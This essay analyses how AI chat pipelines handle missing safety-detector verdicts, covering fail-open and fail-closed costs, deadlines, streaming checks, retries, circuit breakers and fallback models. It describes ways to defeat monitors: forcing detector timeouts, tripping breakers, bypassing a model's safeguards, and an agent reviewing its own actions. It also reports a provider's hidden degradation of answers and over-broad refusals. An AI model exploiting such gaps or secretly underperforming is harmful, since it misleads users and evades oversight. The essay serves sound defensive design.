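Suppose releasing a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. Withholding an answer is then better whenever the probability that it is harmful exceeds a threshold of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

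The rule should use the chance of harm among requests that lack a verdict, rather than the average over all requests. In the chat assistant, 0.05% of all requests would lead to a harmful answer without the output checks. That average is below the threshold, so using it would favour answering. The table compares two cases for one million requests. In both, 1% of harmless requests lose their verdict.

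| | Harmful requests lose their verdict equally often (1%) | Harmful requests lose it five times as often (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests without a verdict | 9,995 | 9,995 |
| Harmful requests without a verdict | 5 | 25 |
| Chance of harm, *p* | 0.05% | about 0.25% |
| Cost of releasing them all | 5,000*B* | 25,000*B* |
| Cost of withholding them all | 9,995*B* | 9,995*B* |
| Cheaper choice | Release | Withhold |

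The decision reverses even though harmful requests are as rare as before. It would reverse if the detector failed to return a verdict just about twice as often for harmful requests as for harmless ones. An operator who has never measured that ratio can't know which column describes the service.

Improving the withheld response has a similar effect. If replacing an error page with a useful message cuts *B* to a tenth, withholding the 9,995 harmless answers does about as much harm as withholding 1,000 did before. That is less than the 5,000 for releasing everything in the middle column, so withholding becomes the better choice there too. This is why the argument depends so heavily on the fourth premise. The size of *B* also explains what goes wrong for the plant engineer. If withholding a good answer is as bad as releasing a harmful one, *B* equals *H* and the threshold is 50%.

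The rule doesn't specify *H*, which is hard to estimate. Harmful answers range from a rude remark to instructions that get somebody killed, and a few of the worst can dominate the average. Operators also have a reason to set *H* too low. They see the complaints about withheld answers themselves, but harmful answers often hurt strangers.

*p* should reflect any verdicts that other detectors did return. A draft that the reviewing language model has passed is less likely to be harmful than one that nothing has checked. Whether it is safe enough depends on how much the detector that passed it overlaps with the one that failed. For example, a clean result from the personal-data detector provides almost no evidence about self-harm.

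### Web browsers and revoked certificates

Web browsers followed a fail-open policy for years, and their engineers argued about it in public. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The organisation that issued the certificate, called a certificate authority, can revoke it early, for example because somebody stole the key. Browsers used to check for this by asking the authority's server through a system called OCSP, but the server didn't always answer.

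ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, describes the two possible policies for when the revocation server doesn't answer. "Hard-fail" (fail-closed) rejects the certificate, and "soft-fail" (fail-open) accepts it. Browsers chose soft-fail for practical reasons. Connections to the revocation servers sometimes failed by chance. Hotel networks often required users to log in through a secure page while blocking everything else, including the revocation server, so users of a hard-fail browser could not have logged in. And if every browser failed closed, an attacker could make many websites unreachable by taking down one revocation service.

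The people the check was meant to stop could make it fail. To use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, for instance with a fake wireless hotspot. Someone in that position can usually block the revocation query too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Even for users who were not under attack, a successful query took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and it told the certificate authority which site the user was visiting.

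The decision rule shows why neither policy looked good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the query fails on 1% of ordinary connections, and that one connection in a million involves an attacker who has a revoked certificate and always blocks the query. Out of a million connections, about 10,000 harmless ones and the single malicious one get no answer. An attack is about a hundred times more likely among these than among connections in general, but a hard-fail browser would still break about 10,000 harmless connections for each attack it stopped.

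Not everyone agreed that hard-fail would cause so many problems. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* describes running Firefox with hard-fail switched on from the time the option first appeared, without a single problem. This is evidence that the setting could work for careful users on good networks, but it doesn't show what would happen to hotel guests, or how well revocation servers would withstand attacks once every browser depended on them.

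Soft-fail is useful in some cases, such as Langley's example of a signed program that arrives by email. An attacker who can send an email usually can't interfere with the recipient's network, so the check will probably run. The value of soft-fail depends on whether the person who benefits from a missing verdict can cause it. Users of an AI service fall between an attacker who can interfere with the network and one who can't. They normally can't cut the connection between the pipeline and a detector, but they choose the length, format and timing of what they send.

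Browsers mostly resolved this dilemma by changing how they learned about revocations, not by switching to hard-fail. Chrome began sending users a list of revoked certificates through its normal update system. An attacker needs to block a live query only during the attack, but has to block updates continuously from the moment of the revocation. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* makes a similar point about lists that a browser downloaded earlier over a trusted network. The weakness of Chrome's list was its coverage. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, recent versions held about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or about 1%.

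Mozilla's system, CRLite, stores a compressed copy of all known revocations on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours, which takes about 300 kilobytes of data a day. Mozilla switched it on for all desktop users with Firefox 137 and planned to stop live queries for the simplest type of certificate in Firefox 142. As CRLite replaced live queries, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. The local list can be up to 12 hours old, but the browser can check it even when the certificate authority's server is down.

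Certificate authorities have been moving away from live queries too. Let's Encrypt, a large free one, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its busiest that year, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month. Aas (2025) explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the main reason was privacy, and he doesn't list the unreliability of the checks as a reason.

Unreliable revocation is one argument for shorter certificates. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced certificates that last 160 hours, so a stolen key soon becomes useless even if no browser receives notice of the theft. Under soft-fail, browsers kept trusting a site when the certificate authority didn't respond, whereas a site with a six-day certificate loses that trust unless the authority keeps renewing the certificate. The site and the authority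 still have days to repair an outage before that happens. Most sites don't use such short certificates yet. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* still gave 90 days as the default in July 2026, and an industry limit of 47 days will apply from March 2029.

An AI service can't copy all of this, because a computer can store a list of revocations in advance but a detector can't check a draft answer until the model writes it. Still, running the detector on the operator's own machines would at least remove one common cause of missing verdicts, the connection to somebody else's server.

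### Policies set by level of risk

A service can respond to a failed check differently depending on the risk of the action. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes an architecture in which a separate component scores each action before a model takes it, and an enforcement layer decides whether to allow it. If scoring takes too long, the enforcement layer blocks high-risk actions and opens a priority case for review. High-risk actions include irreversible operations, the use of privileged tools and anything with a large physical effect. The layer may fail open for lower-risk actions, meaning it allows them without a score, but only if it logs the case and passes it on for later review. Repeated timeouts trip a circuit breaker, a rule that moves the whole service into a reduced mode.

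The proposal also fails closed when the scoring component returns a score that is too uncertain, or when reviewers haven't yet examined enough cases of the same type. In the paper's running example, a patient reports dizziness after starting a medicine, and the model drafts a reassuring reply. If either kind of uncertainty is too high, the draft goes to a reviewer instead of the patient. Malomgré and Simoens tried this on 15 fixed cases from an imagined patient portal. At first the system allowed six and escalated nine. After two rounds of updates to the safety rules, it allowed nine, blocked six and escalated none, so the escalations were temporary in this small demonstration. Neither of the two demonstrations in the main text included a scoring component that timed out, so the timeout policy is untested.

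The decision rule gives one way to set the levels. The next table uses invented costs for four routes in the chat assistant and assumes a 0.25% chance of harm for each, though in practice that chance would also differ between routes.

| Route | *H* compared with *B* | Threshold | Decision at *p* = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and directions | 100 times | about 1% | Answer, and log the missing verdict |
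| General questions | 1,000 times | about 0.1% | Withhold |
| Questions about medicines | 10,000 times | about 0.01% | Withhold |
| Plant engineers with a login | Equal | 50% | Answer, and log the missing verdict |

The pipeline must determine the level of risk without the detector that failed. A rule such as "withhold if the answer is dangerous" cannot be applied, because the detector was supposed to determine whether the answer is dangerous. The pipeline can instead set the level from facts it already has, such as the page where the user opened the chat, the type of account or the tools the model can reach. These facts can be misleading, because a user can open the chat on the page for opening hours and ask about an overdose. A low-risk route therefore needs enforced limits on what the model can discuss, or a working prompt classifier in front of it.

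Logging is a reasonable condition for failing open only if somebody can use the log to repair the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a related idea, "compromise recording", in which a system reliably records a breach that it didn't prevent. This works for a military plan, for example, because commanders who learn that the enemy has it can make a new one. An essay on tianpan.co suggests that ten minutes of failing open may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose filter mostly catches passwords and keys that slipped into the output. A team that finds an exposed key in the log can likewise replace it. But a log can't help a patient who has already followed bad advice, so the essay is right to treat health services, and services used by children, differently.

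### Actions allowed in an emergency

For a machine that moves, doing nothing can also be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate that sits between a language model and a robot and checks that each action belongs to the task a person approved. For ordinary actions, the gate fails closed, rejecting the action if the task has expired, a field is missing, information about the robot's state is out of date, or the checking code crashes. It returns a code with the reason and may ask for clarification or a newly approved task.

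But freezing is unsafe when a robot arm is pressing on somebody's hand. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore allow a small set of actions that a person authorises in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a human for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when the robot may use each one. The conditions matter because even stopping can be wrong in some places, such as the middle of a fire exit.

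Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with an example of the same arrangement, a shop's emergency exit with an alarm. Outsiders can't come in through it, but people inside can leave through it. This exception is only for emergencies, and the alarm alerts staff when someone uses it.

The emergency set must not become a way to bypass the gate. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that the robot's controller should never carry out the model's raw proposal merely because the gate has crashed. They want the gate to be a mandatory part of the path from the model to the motors, so that the model cannot reach the motors if the gate fails. In many text pipelines, by contrast, the application calls the detector separately, so the answer can still reach the user if that call fails.

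The chat assistant's equivalent of an emergency set might be the message with the crisis number and an offer to bring in a person. The model doesn't write either one, so the detector doesn't need to check them. Anyone who can crash the detector can also trigger whatever is in the set, so it should contain only things the operator would be content to let an attacker trigger.

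## Time limits for slow detectors

If the pipeline stops waiting for the reviewing language model after four seconds, an "unsafe" verdict that arrives after nine is no help. At the *deadline*, the pipeline has to handle the request with no more information about the answer than if the detector had crashed. Waiting without a limit doesn't solve this, because users give up and their browsers and apps time out.

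The pipeline can still log a late verdict so that the operator can later check how many withheld answers were safe. But the verdict shouldn't change an outcome the user has already seen. If the assistant says it can't answer and then answers a second later, the user has two contradictory replies.

### Median and tail latency

*Latency* is the time between sending text to a detector and receiving the result. Half of all results arrive within the *median latency*. The slowest few percent make up the *tail*, which engineers describe with percentiles. For example, 99% of results arrive within the 99th-percentile latency. Other programs on the same machine, a queue of earlier requests or an unusually long draft can push a result into the tail.

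The table gives invented latencies for the chat assistant's reviewing model.

| Time since the pipeline sent the draft | Verdicts received by then | Missing verdicts per million if this is the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 50% | 500,000 |
| 2 seconds | 95% | 50,000 |
| 4 seconds | 99% | 10,000 |
| 12 seconds | 99.9% | 1,000 |

An operator who knew only the median might set a two-second deadline, which would lose 50,000 verdicts a day. Extending the deadline to four seconds recovers 40,000 of them, and extending it to twelve recovers only 9,000 more.

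The latency tail matters more when an answer needs several verdicts. Suppose each of the assistant's four detectors independently meets its deadline 99% of the time. All four meet their deadlines 0.99⁴ = 96.06% of the time, so about 39,400 of a million requests lack at least one verdict. That is about eight times the prompt classifier's 4,950 daily false positives, and far more than most operators could send to human reviewers. If each detector meets its deadline 99.9% of the time, the number falls to about 4,000, the same as the earlier figure. Reducing it to 1,000 would require each detector to meet its deadline 99.975% of the time.

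If the detectors share a machine or a supplier, their delays won't be independent. In the extreme case, all four miss their deadlines on the same 10,000 requests, which then have no verdict. With independent delays, 39,400 requests are affected, but about 38,800 of them lack just one verdict, and a request would lose all four about once in 100 days.

Shared failures also come in bursts. Ten thousand requests are about 14 minutes of traffic, so a detector that returned 99% of its verdicts for the day may have missed the rest in a single 14-minute outage. Operators therefore need to track how often several detectors' verdicts go missing together, which each detector's own record doesn't show.

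### Dividing up the time

Running detectors in parallel saves little time when one of them is much slower than the rest. Suppose the output classifier takes 60 milliseconds, the personal-data detector 40 milliseconds and the reviewing model 1.2 seconds. Running them in parallel reduces the total delay only from 1.3 seconds to 1.2 seconds, because the draft still has to wait for the reviewing model.

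Parallel checks save more time when the detectors are about equally slow, though less than the medians suggest. If all three detectors had a median of 1.2 seconds, running them in sequence would take roughly 3.6 seconds. Running them in parallel would usually take longer than 1.2 seconds, because all three would finish by then only one time in eight.

Running detectors in sequence can save money. If the personal-data detector finds a card number, the operator doesn't have to pay for the reviewing model. A parallel pipeline has already called that model by then, but it can still block the draft at the first "unsafe" verdict without waiting for the other detectors.

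Operators can check the prompt before the model call or during it. According to Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, checking first is faster overall for blocked requests because the model never runs. A check that runs during the call adds little delay if it finishes before the model does.

The time limits should add up to a delay users will tolerate. Suppose the assistant's checks may add three seconds in total to the main model's response time. The operator might give the prompt classifier 0.2 seconds and reserve 0.1 seconds for combining the verdicts and sending a prewritten message if a verdict is missing, which leaves 2.7 seconds for checking the draft. Three detectors running in parallel can each use all 2.7 seconds, but in sequence they have to share them. With the latencies in the table, between 1% and 5% of the reviewing model's verdicts would still arrive too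 late even if it had the full 2.7 seconds, so this operator needs a faster reviewer, a longer total time limit or a good response for the users affected.

It helps to give each detector a deadline instead of a fixed amount of time. If the prompt classifier takes only 0.05 seconds, later checks can then use the 0.15 seconds it left over.

Separate time limits can add up to a long wait. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting applications, lets operators set a limit of 1 to 30 seconds on each call to Microsoft's content-safety service. With the default limit of 5 seconds, four calls in sequence could each take 4.9 seconds without timing out, and the user would wait almost 20 seconds. When a call times out, the software rejects the request with HTTP status 503 ("service unavailable"), unless the operator has switched on the fail-open option.

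### Measured latencies at Uber

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. A language model compares each message with descriptions of what the agent may and may not handle, and returns a single token meaning "allow" or "block". It checks the user's message before the agent starts and the agent's reply before the user sees it, so each exchange waits for the detector twice.

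Uber's target is for 90% of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by outside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't meet it consistently because of network and serving delays, so Uber runs an open model on its own machines. The team tested one accelerator, a chip for running such models, at loads from 5 to 50 requests a second:

| Measure | At 5 to 50 requests a second |
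|---|---|
| Median | 19 to 25 milliseconds |
| 90th percentile | 57 to 61 milliseconds |
| 99th percentile | 77 milliseconds at the lowest load, 104 at the highest |

The 99th-percentile latency crossed 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second, although the chip was never more than 65% busy. An operator watching only the median would have seen it rise by a few milliseconds. If 100 milliseconds were a hard deadline, about 1% of calls would miss it at that load, and about 2% of exchanges would lack one of their two verdicts. But the paper treats 100 milliseconds as a target and doesn't cover what happens to a call that takes longer.

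These results are good, but they cover only the call to the model, not network or application time. The paper's comparison of candidate models lists a median of 95 milliseconds for the same model, about four times as long. New serving software cut latency by only about 30%, too little to explain the gap, so the conditions presumably differed in other ways.

The fastest candidate in that comparison had a median latency of 81 milliseconds, which would have saved a little time, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set. Uber gained speed in other ways. For example, about 93% of the input is instructions that are the same for every request, so the system can process them once and reuse the result.

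The system also rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens before it reaches the accelerator, so that long inputs don't delay other requests. This affects 2.1% of production traffic. In the chat assistant, that would be 21,000 requests a day, more than four times the prompt classifier's false positives. Pal and colleagues don't describe what those users see. Rejecting a long prompt is better than counting it as safe, but a user who pasted in a harmless contract needs to know that it was rejected for its length. The latency figures also look better than they otherwise would because they exclude these long prompts.

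### Checking an answer while it streams

Chat assistants usually stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. If an output detector can't keep up, the display has to wait. The next table compares three arrangements for a 2,000-character answer, assuming that the model writes 200 characters a second and each check takes 0.3 seconds.

| Arrangement | First text appears after | What the user has read when an "unsafe" verdict arrives | What the user has read if no verdict arrives |
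|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer until the check finishes | 10.3 seconds | Nothing | Nothing |
| Release checked segments of 200 characters | 1.3 seconds | Earlier segments, all checked | Earlier segments, all checked |
| Release text at once and check in the background | Almost immediately | Possibly the unsafe text and more after it | Possibly the whole answer, unchecked |

By default, Azure collects some text, runs the filters, then releases or blocks that text, and repeats this until the answer ends, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, does much the same in its default "synchronous" mode, as described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

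Small segments let the service reject text sooner but can require more calls, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which documents a gateway that calls Amazon's checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default segment size of 50 characters for agents on Bedrock, so the 2,000-character answer would need 40 checks.

Each of those calls can also miss its deadline. If each has an independent 99.9% chance of finishing on time, at least one of the 40 will be late in 3.9% of answers, and those answers will stop partway. Using two segments of 1,000 characters would reduce that share to 0.2%.

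Small segments also give a detector less text to work with. A card number can be split across two segments, and dangerous instructions can look harmless when read 50 characters at a time. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* describes a gateway that holds either the full answer or a window of it, depending on the check, to catch matches that span two pieces of the stream. Where the buffer is adjustable, the default limit is 262,144 bytes. The gateway blocks an answer that exceeds the limit unless the operator has chosen to release such answers without a full check.

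A partial answer can be unsafe even if all the released text has been checked. The assistant might display "You can take two tablets" just before the check on "unless you are taking blood thinners" times out. For questions about medicines, the service should probably hold the whole answer until it has been checked, and the reviewing model needs the full text anyway.

Azure and Bedrock also offer an "asynchronous" mode, which releases text at once and checks it in the background. On Azure, a signal that the text breaks the rules arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, and the stream then stops. In the example, 1,000 characters is about 170 words, or five seconds of text. A stranger's home address takes fewer than 100 characters, so all of it, or all of a short answer, could be on the screen before the signal arrives.

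AWS gives no comparable limit for Bedrock. Once its checks find inappropriate content, Bedrock blocks the rest of the answer, but the user may already have seen that content. Bedrock also can't mask sensitive information in this mode.

Microsoft recommends that applications redact text that the filters flag late. This is worth doing, but it doesn't help if the user has already read or copied the text, or the application has read it aloud. If the verdict never arrives, nothing triggers the redaction. In effect, asynchronous checking is fail-open for any text already on the screen, regardless of other settings.

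An application that redacts text also has to know how much of the text has been fully checked. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". One message marks characters 65 to 1,056 as safe in all four harm categories. The next flags the same range as protected material and ends the stream. The `check_offset` field, which gives the position up to which moderation is complete, is 65 in both messages. An application that relied on the first message alone would have treated about 990 characters as safe just before the filter rejected them. The field may not reach the end of the text even when nothing is flagged. In the sample of a clean stream, its final value is 506, although the last message covers text up to 571.

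When Microsoft (2023) announced asynchronous filtering, it restricted the feature to approved customers because users might see harmful text. Microsoft's *Content filtering* still listed that restriction in October 2024, but by April 2026 the feature was open to all customers. The 1,000-character window was the same in both versions, so a faster signal doesn't explain the wider access. Microsoft now suggests asynchronous filtering for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. This seems sensible because a few seconds of bad text do less harm in a programmer's editor than in a conversation with a patient.

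### Retries and duplicate requests

If a detector returns no verdict, the pipeline can send the request again. A retry makes sense after a brief network fault if it fits within the original deadline. It makes less sense for an input that is too long, because the second attempt will fail too. The pipeline should retry only when a verdict is missing. A reviewing language model may give different verdicts on the same text, so a pipeline that retried "unsafe" verdicts could repeat the request until it got a "safe" one.

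Retries can do serious damage when the detector is overloaded. At one million requests a day, the prompt classifier receives about 11.6 requests a second. Suppose it loses a machine and can handle only 10. Without retries, 1.6 requests a second go without a verdict. If the pipeline makes up to three attempts per request, the retries add load, which raises the failure rate and causes more retries. The load settles at about 20.6 calls a second, of which about half fail. The retries nearly double the load without producing more verdicts, because the classifier still returns at most 10 a second.

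That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier spends no time on requests it can't answer by their deadlines. In practice, it may work through a queue of requests whose deadlines have already passed. It can then be fully busy without producing one useful verdict, and it may stay that way after the lost machine returns. Retries multiply across layers, so if the application and the gateway each make up to three attempts, one user's request can cause nine calls.

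Operators can limit the damage by capping retries, for example at 10% of ordinary traffic, which would keep the load in the example under 13 calls a second. Random pauses between attempts also help, because they stop thousands of failed requests from being retried at the same moment. A detector should also drop any request whose deadline has passed.

A duplicate request can work better than a retry when a detector is slow but not overloaded. The pipeline sends the draft to one copy of the reviewing model and, if no verdict has arrived after two seconds, sends it to a second copy. It then uses whichever verdict arrives first. This adds only about 5% to the number of calls, because 95% of verdicts arrive within two seconds.

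With a four-second deadline, the pipeline gets no verdict only if the first copy takes more than four seconds (1%) and the second takes more than two (5%). If the delays are independent, that happens for 0.05% of requests, so missing verdicts fall from 10,000 a day to 500. The benefit is much smaller if the draft causes the delay, because a long or borderline text slows both copies. It also shrinks if both copies run on the same overloaded supplier.

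### The circuit breaker

Waiting for a detector that is down is pointless. In the 21-minute failure from the earlier example, about 14,600 people would each wait out a four-second deadline, or about 16 hours in total. A *circuit breaker* stops calls to the detector after repeated failures. The terms come from electrical wiring and can be confusing, because a "closed" breaker lets calls through and an "open" one stops them.

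The chat assistant's breaker might work like this:

1. While it is closed, the pipeline calls the detector normally and keeps track of the last 100 results.
2. If more than half of those calls failed to return a verdict, the breaker opens. At normal traffic, 100 requests take about nine seconds to arrive.
3. While it is open, the pipeline makes no calls and records each verdict as missing straight away. Users immediately get the response that the operator chose for this case.
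4. After 30 seconds, the pipeline sends a few test calls. If they succeed, the breaker closes. Otherwise it stays open for another 30 seconds.

Skipping the call spares users a wait and gives the detector time to recover. But a breaker controls only whether the detector is called, and someone still has to decide what to do with the answers in the meantime. If the assistant's code carries on without the check, as an online shop can without its recommendations, every answer goes out unchecked until the breaker closes.

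The test calls should use fixed texts with known verdicts, some safe and some unsafe. Otherwise, a detector that labels everything "safe" would look healthy and close the breaker. The breaker should also count only missing verdicts, since a run of "unsafe" verdicts may mean the detector is working correctly. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly keeps timeouts separate from denials.

An attacker can trip the circuit breaker for everyone by sending enough inputs that make the detector time out. Excluding oversized inputs from the failure count helps, as does limiting how much any one account can add to it.

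### Longer deadlines for higher-risk requests

Some operators might want to wait longer for a verdict when more is at stake. Suppose 5% of the assistant's requests, or 50,000 a day, are questions about medicines, and the operator extends the reviewing model's deadline for them from 4 seconds to 12. With the latencies given earlier, the number of these requests without a verdict by the deadline falls from 500 a day to 50. The other 49,500 wait no longer than before, because their verdicts already arrive within 4 seconds.

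If this route fails open, the extension improves safety, because 450 answers that would have gone out unchecked now get a verdict first. If it fails closed, the service was already withholding the 500 answers, so the main benefit is that more people get an answer. The service can now release the safe answers among the 450, but it will also release any harmful ones that the reviewing model misses.

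The proposal works badly during an outage, when everyone on the route waits 12 seconds instead of 4 and still gets nothing. Waiting requests also take up memory and connections. If the reviewing model hung completely, a 12-second deadline on the medicines route would leave about seven requests waiting at a time, which is harmless, but the same deadline for all traffic would leave about 139. An attacker could raise either number by sending slow requests, so the operator should cap how many may wait.

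High-risk requests can also be urgent. Twelve seconds of a blank screen is a long time for somebody who has just taken too many pills. The assistant can show an emergency number immediately and say that it is still checking the answer.

With those precautions, the longer deadline is worthwhile on the medicines route, but only while the breaker is closed and the reviewing model is returning verdicts on other requests. The 50 people a day who wait 12 seconds and get no verdict still need some other response.

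## Fallback detectors, models and restricted services

The 50 people a day whose questions about medicines still have no verdict after 12 seconds need something other than an ordinary answer. During an outage, everyone else does too. A *fallback* is the substitute check or reduced service that the operator has prepared for them. It can be a simpler detector, a less capable model, a restricted version of the service, or the usual answer sent later. People can also handle a small share of the requests.

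### A simpler backup detector

A backup detector is less accurate than the main one, but with it most users can still get an ordinary answer. How much less accurate it is depends on the task. Payment-card numbers follow a fixed format with a built-in check digit, so a few lines of pattern-matching code can do that part of the personal-data detector's job quite well. A list of patterns can't replace the reviewing language model, because that model has to judge each answer in context.

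The table shows a full outage of the chat assistant's main output detector over one million requests, assuming that detector is the only output check. As before, 500 of the drafts are harmful. The rates are illustrative. The main detector catches 95% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, while the backup catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%.

| Arrangement | Harmful answers released | Harmless answers withheld |
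|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 25 | about 5,000 |
| Outage, fail-open | 500 | 0 |
| Outage, fail-closed | 0 | 999,500 |
| Outage, backup detector | 150 | about 50,000 |

The backup is much worse than the main detector on both counts. But it stops 350 harmful answers that a fail-open pipeline would release, and it lets the pipeline serve about 949,500 people whom a fail-closed pipeline would turn away.

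The earlier decision rule applies to the three outage policies. If *H* is the loss from releasing a harmful answer and *B* is the loss from withholding a harmless one, the total loss is 500*H* for failing open, 999,500*B* for failing closed, and 150*H* + 49,975*B* for using the backup. The backup therefore has the smallest loss when *H* is between about 143 and 6,330 times *B*. In the earlier example of routes with different risks, *H* is 1,000 times *B* for general questions, so the backup is the best policy there. Answering without a check would be better for opening hours (100 times), and withholding everything would be better for medicines (10,000 times). This assumes that harmful drafts are equally common on every route.

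Only one in 144 of the roughly 50,300 drafts the backup flags is harmful, so a flag is a reason to withhold the answer but a poor reason to suspend the user's account. The table also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt is independent, someone who gets the model to write three harmful drafts has a 14% chance of getting at least one past the main detector and a 66% chance of getting one past the backup. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting repeated attempts while the backup is in use.

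A backup on the same supplier's servers as the main detector will become unreachable in the same network fault. A document that is too long for the main detector may also be too long for the backup. Suppose the backup is also down in one outage out of five. If the pipeline then fails open, the average number of harmful answers released per million requests rises from 150 to 220. If it fails closed, that number falls to 120, but the average number of harmless answers withheld rises from 50,000 to about 240,000. An operator who adds a backup therefore still has to choose between failing open and failing closed.

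Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a backup of this kind. In its "auto mode", a classifier reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic, a server does this review where it can, and Claude Code sends its own classifier requests if the server doesn't review the session. Those requests normally go to Claude Sonnet 5. If that model is unavailable, Claude Code generally uses the model already running the agent, so the same model proposes and reviews the action. This is better than no review, but a model whose reasoning led it to propose a bad action may well approve that action.

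### A less capable model

When a detector is meant to stop a powerful model from helping with something dangerous, the operator can switch to a weaker model instead of replacing the detector. The weaker model can't write a working cyberattack if it lacks the skill, even if nothing checks its output. The user still gets an answer, though probably a poorer one.

Falling back to a weaker model works only if the danger comes from the model's skill. A weaker model may give worse advice about medicines, and it can copy a stranger's address out of a document just as easily. It may also be easier to talk into a harmful answer. If one company hosts both models and the detector, a single outage can disable all three.

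Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented example of a service that switches models for safety. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier language model development, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that Fable 5 would hand certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that couldn't complete the most dangerous ones.

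The service uses this fallback when the detector has run and returned "unsafe", not when the detector has failed. It therefore has more information about the request than it would in an outage.

In Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8, as expected if the switch to Opus 4.8 works. But a switch protects only against things that the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't. Soon after launch, researchers at Amazon reported prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the bypass was minor, but it also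 means that the researchers could have got much the same information if the classifier had caught their prompts and passed them to Opus 4.8.

A fallback also lets an operator tolerate more false positives. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to flag requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch. Falling back to Opus lowers *B* in the decision rule, because a user with a harmless question gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. The biology filters were strict too. A writer at the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got the weaker model. That matters much more to a biologist who pays for the stronger model than to a curious reader, and Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August, and its *Claude Fable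 5.2* describes the change as a substantial reduction in false positives.

### The dispute over hidden degradation

At launch, Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would answer them itself rather than switch to another model, but safeguards would make its answers less effective. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to the original wording of the system card, preserved in a software developer's blog post (Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), or 300 requests a day in a service the size of the chat assistant.

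Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling the plan "appalling". Critics worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably, and that nobody could tell when an answer had been made worse on purpose. Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would switch these users to Opus 4.8 and tell them so.

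*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation of why it originally chose a hidden safeguard. A visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to be robust against people probing it to find out what triggers it. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

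A notice can help attackers probe a safeguard, because they can use it to work out which wording to change. But a hidden safeguard also hides its mistakes from the people they affect. A researcher whose harmless request set it off might have spent a week looking for a fault in their own code, or published a test score that was too low. They would have had no reason to complain to Anthropic, so the company would have had trouble learning how many false positives there were.

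Anthropic has since found another way to discourage probing. According to the June 2026 version of its developer page *Refusals and fallback*, it didn't charge for a refusal that arrived before any output. It now charges for such refusals in three categories, including frontier-model development, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose those categories because, as of September, it was measuring few false positives in them. So within about three months the visible safeguard was fairly precise by the company's own count. The tradeoff seems to have been mostly about time, though Anthropic may not have been able to launch the safeguard in that state in June.

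### What the user and the developer receive

When a developer's request to Fable 5 through its programming interface (API) is flagged, the API does not switch to a fallback model by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the response has HTTP status 200, a `stop_reason` of "refusal", and a `category` field that gives the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The category can be empty, so an application should check `stop_reason` instead. If the request is flagged before the model has written anything, the response contains no text. An application that ignores the extra fields then shows the user a blank space, which is safer than the unfiltered text from Azure.

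Developers can enable a fallback by naming up to three other models or by letting Anthropic choose one based on the category. For requests that try to extract the model's internal reasoning, Anthropic recommends no fallback, and the refusal stands. When another model does answer, the response names that model, marks where the handoff occurred and lists every attempt.

A flag can also arrive partway through a streamed answer. The fallback model then continues from the text already on the screen. If the application asked for the whole answer at once, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts from the beginning.

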